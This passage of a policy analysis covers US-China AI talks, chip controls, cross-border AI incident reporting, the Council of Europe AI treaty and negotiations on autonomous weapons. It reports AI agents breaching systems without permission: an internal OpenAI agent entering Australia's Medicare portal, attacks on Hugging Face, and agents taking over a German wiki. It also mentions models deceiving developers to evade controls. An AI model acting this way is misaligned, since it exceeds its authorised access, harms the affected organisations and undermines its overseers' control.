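A meeting in October would have satisfied "by November" but not "in November", though the difference may only reflect a translator's choice. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments apparently count the September session as the first. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, however, describes the November talks as inaugural.

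Neither side's passage defines an incident, limits a model or requires anyone to test one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Yeni Şafak reported that Bessent suggested more specific topics, including what to do about autonomous agents that nobody can control and how to stop non-state actors from acquiring cyber and biological weapons capabilities. Those topics would cover both loss of control and misuse, but the agreed phrase "risks and benefits" doesn't oblige either delegation to discuss them.

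### What happened in November

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that both governments had promised for November. Global Times and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* both report what was said about AI at the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

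Meetings of other US-China bodies were better documented that month. The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In September the two governments had promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. Officers from both sides met to discuss this in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Another group met in Shanghai later in the month to discuss encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI is a reason to doubt that an AI meeting took place, but it isn't proof, because governments sometimes keep early sessions quiet.

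The incident channel doesn't appear to be operating yet. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and no report describes either government using it.

Neither September passage names a leader for the dialogue. Bessent has spoken most often for the United States, so the Treasury seems to have taken over from the National Security Council and the State Department, which led on the subject in 2024. China's commerce ministry announced the September session, and its foreign ministry has also spoken about the dialogue.

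There is some case for choosing the Treasury, because it shares responsibility for Washington's early-access framework for new models. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up work. The obvious American agency to evaluate models is the testing institute at NIST, which has a small budget and lost two directors in 2026.

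The most concrete news from Shenzhen came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target in a war already under way would violate the first version but probably not the second.

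VOA found that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. Xi's published remark that AI should always remain under human control doesn't mention the military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody clearly defines which decisions must stay with people. China-US Focus, writing about the earlier official talks, had warned that even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce. This agreement is weaker than parallel statements would be, because it is unwritten and only one side has described it.

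The Pentagon's rules could give one sign of whether the Shenzhen understanding has any effect. Tanner and colleagues report that in June Trump ordered the Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If a later version repeated the Shenzhen wording, the understanding would at least have reached the people who have to follow it.

Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In Shenzhen, he described the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching.

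### The G20 summit in Miami

The two presidents may have another chance to talk at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. In September both planned to attend each other's summits, Mint reported. On 4 December Trump said he expected China to be represented, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026), a report from Russian state media. That isn't quite a promise that Xi will come. (Trump said Russia would be represented too, and that he expected it to send a senior official instead of Vladimir Putin.)

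The summit looks like a better setting for a bilateral deal than for a G20 one. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported as early as July that sources shared this view. Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The United States has also narrowed the agenda to its own economic priorities and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), which cites Reuters. A joint G20 text on severe AI risk therefore seems unlikely. Finishing the incident channel would require agreement only between the United States and China, two of the 34 delegations that Washington expects.

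### Chip controls and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that can't buy these chips can sometimes rent them from data centres in other countries and train their models over the internet. The new rules restrict this remote access. China can still buy the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, but only with licences.

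The American officials who handle AI cooperation also handle the restrictions. Bessent's Treasury and Marco Rubio's State Department helped draft the latest ones, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, and both men sat with Trump when he met Xi three days later.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), published during the May visit. A rival can copy a model by stealing its weights, or by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. A distilled model may have much of the original's skill without all of its safeguards.

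These accusations make work on safety harder. To explain how a safeguard failed, a laboratory may have to reveal how the safeguard works, and officials who think the other side steals models will want to reveal as little as possible. Similarly, a Chinese ministry that used the incident channel to report an accident with a copied model might also give Washington evidence of the copying.

### Whether chip controls block cooperation

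Chip controls have not stopped the two governments from meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rules, but on 18 November Xi welcomed Trump at the airport. Ng reports that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI the next day.

The export controls may even have given Beijing a reason to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option. This gives Washington some leverage, but there is no sign that it has used the controls to obtain concessions on safety. It could, for example, offer licences for better chips if Chinese developers agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but nobody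 has reported such an offer.

An offer of that kind may not tempt Beijing much. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, as Chinese companies try to build their own chips. Better chips might interest Beijing more, but selling them would reduce the lead that the controls are meant to protect. China also has leverage, because it can restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

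Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that officials start with a short list of narrowly defined model risks that they can treat as technical problems, and share tools for reducing them. Any talks on export controls would proceed separately, and limits on releasing models would have to wait until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also recommends a narrow scope, with regular meetings. It cites as a precedent the military maritime agreement whose members met in Shanghai in November.

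The United States and China made their September session on AI part of their trade talks. This has some advantages, since the trade talks involve senior officials, had reached their eighth round by September, and deal with matters that both presidents care about. But it ties the AI dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. A new US Congress takes office the same month, and Democrats, who will control it, have signalled that they want stricter chip controls.

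China has broken off useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement and suspended talks on climate change. The main risk from chip controls is therefore probably that a trade dispute ends the AI dialogue before it has done any technical work. Moving the dialogue out of the trade talks would give it some protection, though not much if the whole relationship deteriorated.

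### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

While the presidents were meeting, their governments were recruiting other countries into rival groupings. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined around a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement that takes a pro-growth approach to AI.

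Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding and concerns supply, so members have no duty to test models or report accidents. As part of Pax Silica, the State Department is offering money for a platform that would record where chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. The platform's purpose is commercial, but it could also be useful for safety, because any future agreement to limit very large training runs would depend on knowing where the chips are.

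China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Its tentative headquarters is in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. A founding agreement may bind members more firmly than Pax Silica's declaration, for instance by requiring them to pay contributions. But Tanner and colleagues mention no safety duties, and the organization's stated purpose doesn't suggest any. An action plan that China's planning agency released at the same conference does include "security governance" among its eight areas of cooperation, along with computing and open ecosystems.

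A country that joins either group gains access to technology, finance or markets, but neither group is a safety alliance. Membership won't help its government find out whether an imported model can help someone make a pathogen. Competition between the two superpowers could slightly weaken safety, because one that attached strict safety conditions to its exports might lose customers to the other.

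### Whether two governments are enough

The case for leaving safety agreements to the United States and China rests on the concentration of advanced AI in those two countries. In 2025 they had about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and most of the companies that could train a frontier model are under their laws. If both governments banned the release of any model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and enforced the ban, they would reduce much of the danger from new models even if no other country signed. If either stayed out, an agreement among all the other countries would not cover many of the most capable models. Two governments can also keep secrets and make trades that a conference of 193 countries can't.

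There is a strong case that any serious agreement needs both the United States and China, but a deal between only those two would need other governments' help fairly soon. Mistral, an AI developer, is French, and anyone can run a model with public weights. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. A company that faced strict rules at home could also rent computers in a third country, and Washington is now trying to stop Chinese companies from doing this.

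Opponents argue that a bilateral deal excludes most of the people who bear the risk. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, for example, Australia's government most needed to know. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would have carried the warning to China, and Australia would have depended on an American official deciding to call.

The two governments might also agree on rules that suit them but harm others. For example, they could keep powerful models from non-state actors, as Bessent wants, by stopping developers from publishing their models' weights. Hospitals and ministries in poorer countries may rely on freely available models and would have no say in a decision to withdraw them.

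The objection about exclusion is much more convincing for some agreements than for others. Every country benefits if a call between Washington and Beijing keeps an accident from becoming a military crisis, so there is little reason for the other 191 UN members to approve the phone line first. They have a much better claim to take part in talks about who may use the technology. The two governments could easily meet part of the objection by promising to pass on any warning that concerns a third country, but neither of the September passages includes such a promise.

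Other countries' chances of joining the talks later depend on a disagreement between the United States and China. After the September summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and said the UN should have a central role in governing it, Yeni Şafak reported. Kratsios wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China presents the bilateral talks as a step towards a wider system, while the United States takes part on the condition that they do not become one. The American position will probably prevail for now, because a wider system would need both countries. Until that changes, governments such as Australia's or Kenya's will probably influence these talks more by lobbying the United States or China directly than by asking for a seat.

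## How governments warn each other about AI incidents

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September would carry warnings between the two governments. No government is publicly known to have sent another government such a warning in 2026. Yet by late September, at least four large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had admitted that their models had entered real computer systems without permission, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. In the best-documented cases, the news came from the developer, the victim or the press.

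### The Medicare breach by date

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament.

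| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
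| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

(It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in. Counting from that date makes the delay before the email 84 days.)

More than half of that delay passed before OpenAI's first record of anyone there knowing about the breach. The company found it while reviewing old test runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened those 54 days, but better monitoring might have. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks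 ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the 29-day delay that followed. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said he had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

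The Australian government then caused a further delay. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tip-offs from the public, and the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about OpenAI's slowness but also ordered investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email.

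Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI incidents, so OpenAI largely decided for itself when to write and to whom. The published accounts mention no warning from the American government and no role for the UN, the OECD or the network of testing institutes, although Australia and the United States both belong to that network. Albanese disclosed the breach to reporters while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly.

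OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Albanese later called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A more harmful intrusion could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

### Hugging Face, Anthropic and a German wiki

News of the attack on Hugging Face travelled much faster, probably because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. It told the public the next day (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

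No American legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, Fortune (2026) reported in September. After the July announcement, Congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure and international cooperation, according to The National (2026). The attackers reached five customer datasets, and if any belonged to foreign customers, their governments presumably learned about it from the news. The Security Council heard about the attack two months later.

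California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack. The state claims public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so the case doesn't depend on a duty to report. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays a report by NBC News. If these figures are right, a foreign ministry that relied on published cases would have known about roughly a third of the incidents. OpenAI may have privately warned some of those affected, since it told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide.

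Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It is unclear whether any government was told earlier. In October the company told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. The government can't check this finding without access to the transcripts.

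After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, a website that its users can edit, the company sent an incident report to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it had received the report, according to Fortune. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters had reported it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that, according to Reuters, the company's leaders had known for weeks. Without the date of receipt, outsiders can't tell whether the EU's reporting rules alerted officials before the incident became public.

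### Who has to report to whom

The existing rules mostly require or encourage companies to tell a regulator. None obliges one national government to warn another.

| Scheme | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Duty to warn other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code | None towards countries outside the EU |
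| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| OECD incident monitor | Nobody; it draws on press articles | The public | None | None |
| G7 code of conduct | Developers, voluntarily | Other developers, governments and researchers | None | None |
| Australia's planned rules | AI developers | The Australian government | Not yet set | None announced |

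Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets no number of days for reporting incidents, although Fortune cites it as the source of the 15-day and two-day deadlines. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI's complaint that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that nobody intended.

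The European rules are the closest thing to an international system, because the AI Office, which receives the reports, serves 27 countries. The AI Act also allows but does not require the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, provided it has a confidentiality agreement with them.

California's law, SB 53, covers a narrower set of incidents. It includes a loss of control or a theft of model weights that leads to death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified. Officials may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government,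 but the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients.

The OECD has mainly contributed a shared vocabulary. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In February 2025 it proposed a common reporting format with 29 criteria. Its public monitor labels events described in news articles, so it could not have warned Australia about a breach that no journalist knew of. The monitor also includes minor events. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) records a failure of about four hours that caused only inconvenience.

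The G7's code of conduct doesn't set up a line between the seven governments.

Australia has gone furthest in responding to a particular incident. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including closer work with other countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting, though the press described the plan as requiring it. The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

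### What a warning system needs

The obvious model for warnings about AI incidents is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later.

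A warning system has to define the events that governments must report. The Convention covers accidents that release or are likely to release radioactive material, even if nobody has been hurt, when the material may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. An AI equivalent could cover any case in which a model enters a computer system in another country without permission. That would have included the Medicare breach, but it could also produce hundreds of reports about trivial intrusions. Governments would probably need to limit it to targets such as ministries, hospitals and power grids.

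It also needs a deadline. The Convention requires notice "forthwith", with details to follow as they become available. AI incidents would need two deadlines, one for the company to tell its own government and another for that government to tell the country affected. If OpenAI had been required to report to the US government within 15 days of 12 August, and the US government to call the Australian government within two more days, Australia would have known by 29 August, 12 days before the email arrived. With a first deadline of 48 hours, it would have known by 16 August.

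A warning only helps if it reaches the right office. Under the Convention, each country names a contact point, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that receives the warnings and passes them on, keeps its own open around the clock. For AI, governments could build on the directory of national contacts for cyber incidents that the UN has run since 2024. A company could still write to the wrong office, as OpenAI did, unless someone tells it which one to use.

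Protecting secrets is harder, because a government that describes a flaw in detail may help someone else exploit it before the owner fixes it, and companies fear that an admission will be used against them. Australia's review suggests protections for those who disclose incidents, modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules that restrict what authorities may do with information about cyber attacks. A first warning can also leave out most sensitive details. The Australian government, for example, mainly needed to know which portal the agent had entered, when, and what it had taken.

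Finally, governments should have to answer each other. The Convention requires a country that has sent a warning to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, to an affected country's requests for more information. The recipient of an AI warning should probably also have to acknowledge it, given how long OpenAI's email took to reach anyone senior.

### Why 1986 is a generous comparison

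Radiation revealed the Soviet Union's Chernobyl accident within two days, but Australian officials went almost three months without noticing the Medicare breach. A government that keeps quiet about an AI incident has a fair chance of never being found out, so it has less reason to accept a duty to report one.

Governments run or license nuclear reactors, so they normally hear about an accident early. When an AI incident happens, the developer knows first and its government may know nothing. A convention on AI incidents would therefore do little unless the countries that host frontier developers, above all the United States and China, first required those companies to report incidents to their own governments.

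When governments negotiated the 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, the IAEA was almost 30 years old, and the voluntary guidelines on reportable releases it had published in 1985 supplied much of the groundwork. The OECD's reporting format could serve the same purpose for an AI treaty, which is a good reason to finish it now, even if hardly any government uses it until there is a disaster.

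The Convention has no penalties, makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, and lets the country where an accident happens judge whether it could matter abroad. Governments accepted even these terms only after a disaster that killed people and contaminated farmland across Europe, and no AI incident disclosed in 2026 did comparable damage.

A single country could take a smaller step without waiting for a treaty. Australia's planned regulator will receive reports from developers whose models operate worldwide, and some of those reports may concern other countries. The law due in 2027 could require the regulator to pass those reports on to the countries concerned. Bot Mutiny lists the six obligations that the Australian government is considering, and all of them apply to companies, not the regulator.

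## Treaties and weapons negotiations

No treaty yet requires governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Governments have come closer to binding rules on human rights and autonomous weapons. They concluded a convention on AI and human rights in 2024, though it does not seem to have entered into force. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

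### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the organisation calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The members had negotiated it for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

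Each party to the convention must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if a welfare office stops a woman's payments because software flagged her as a likely fraudster, she should be able to get enough information about the system to contest the decision. Governments must also keep AI from undermining elections, and must assess and reduce risks, with stricter measures where harm is more likely or more severe.

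The negotiators found other private companies a harder subject, and let each government either apply the convention's duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose. Those measures could be a strict law or something much softer. Governments announce their choice in a declaration. The EU filed one about private actors when it ratified, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.

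The convention has wide exemptions. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The research exemption matters for frontier models because developers use their most capable systems internally for months before release. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was internal. It is unclear whether the convention would cover such a case, though a lawyer could argue that it would because the agent reached a real health database.

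Parties to the convention review each other's compliance through reports, which each must submit to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly afterwards. Each must also have a domestic body that oversees compliance. The convention sets up no court and no fines. Someone harmed in a Council of Europe member state may be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

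### Who has joined, and whether it covers catastrophic risk

Irish Tech News reported that the first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). China has not signed.

Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty has been slow. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month waiting period, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the organisation, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. There is no sign that enough others have ratified. If the last ratification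 needed had arrived on 10 December 2026, the treaty would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

The European Parliament approved the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU probably has to change little in its own rules to comply. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as putting existing EU policies into an internationally recognised framework. A country without an AI law would have to do more to comply.

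The convention covers catastrophic risk only indirectly. A model that guides a novice through making a nerve agent threatens the right to life, so a party would have to address it. Parties must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights. But each government decides what is incompatible and what to do about companies. The convention sets no capability thresholds, requires no tests before release and creates no duty to stop training a model. Its drafters were mostly thinking about people affected by automated decisions, and it seems a decent treaty for that purpose but a poor substitute for rules on frontier models.

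### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. For example, a soldier might send a drone over a stretch of road to hit any vehicle that matches the profile of a tank. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, so commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all, and few would need a frontier model, so a treaty on them would not address most of the Bletchley agenda.

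Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported that members agreed at that year's review conference to continue talks but did not open treaty negotiations.

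The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, including one about the timetable. The annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to adopting a report, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

The CCW's members made some progress on substance. In 2023, they asked an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording allowed governments that opposed a treaty to help draft text that might become one. The group's Dutch chair kept a "rolling text" of possible rules and revised it after each session.

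Disputes were often about how much control a person must keep. At consultations before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. One delegation wanted a ban on systems that don't allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

More governments came to see the text as a good enough basis for negotiations. Brazil spoke for 42 of them in September 2025. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March session, partly because a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) among them. That is just over half the CCW's membership, enough to win an ordinary vote but not to reach a decision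 by consensus.

In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), saying that it captured much of the group's discussions and reflected areas where views converged. American and Russian opposition then raised doubts about whether the group would agree on anything, as Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), but the group adopted its final report on 4 September. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the adopted version heavily watered down. The ICRC's praise was for the August draft and may not apply to the adopted version.

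### The 2026 target and the November conference

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called on governments to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. The CCW's members responded by giving their expert group a mandate that lasted until 2026 but did not include negotiating one, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Some later accounts, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), describe the target as starting negotiations by the deadline, not concluding an instrument, but governments did neither in time.

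Their last chance was the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week.

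| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
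| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold wants a treaty, so his account isn't neutral. But the conference's Swiss president also told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

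The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only "elements" rather than a whole instrument. But Russia or the United States can still block the content in the expert group, and can block the legal status again when the CCW's members consider the result. Governments that had wanted a binding protocol by 2028 are unlikely to have even an agreed text by then.

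Procedural disputes also kept the conference from its ordinary job of reviewing how governments apply existing rules. Nakamitsu called that "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Løvold said Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday.

### General Assembly votes on weapons and nuclear command

A single country can't block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where governments have voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. That year, 164 states supported the first resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask CCW members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in committee. The number of states in favour has hardly changed in three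 years, and the most important change came in 2025, when the United States, which had voted for the earlier resolutions, joined Russia in voting against.

In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asked governments for their views, terms that most armed forces could accept without changing their procedures.

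Governments disagreed much more about AI in nuclear command. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States did so even though it had promised with Britain and France in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made a similar promise in 2024. A state with nuclear weapons can accept a limit that it words itself and still not want 118 governments, most of them without such weapons, to start setting limits for it. Russia isn't known to have made a comparable public promise.

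### The summits on responsible military AI

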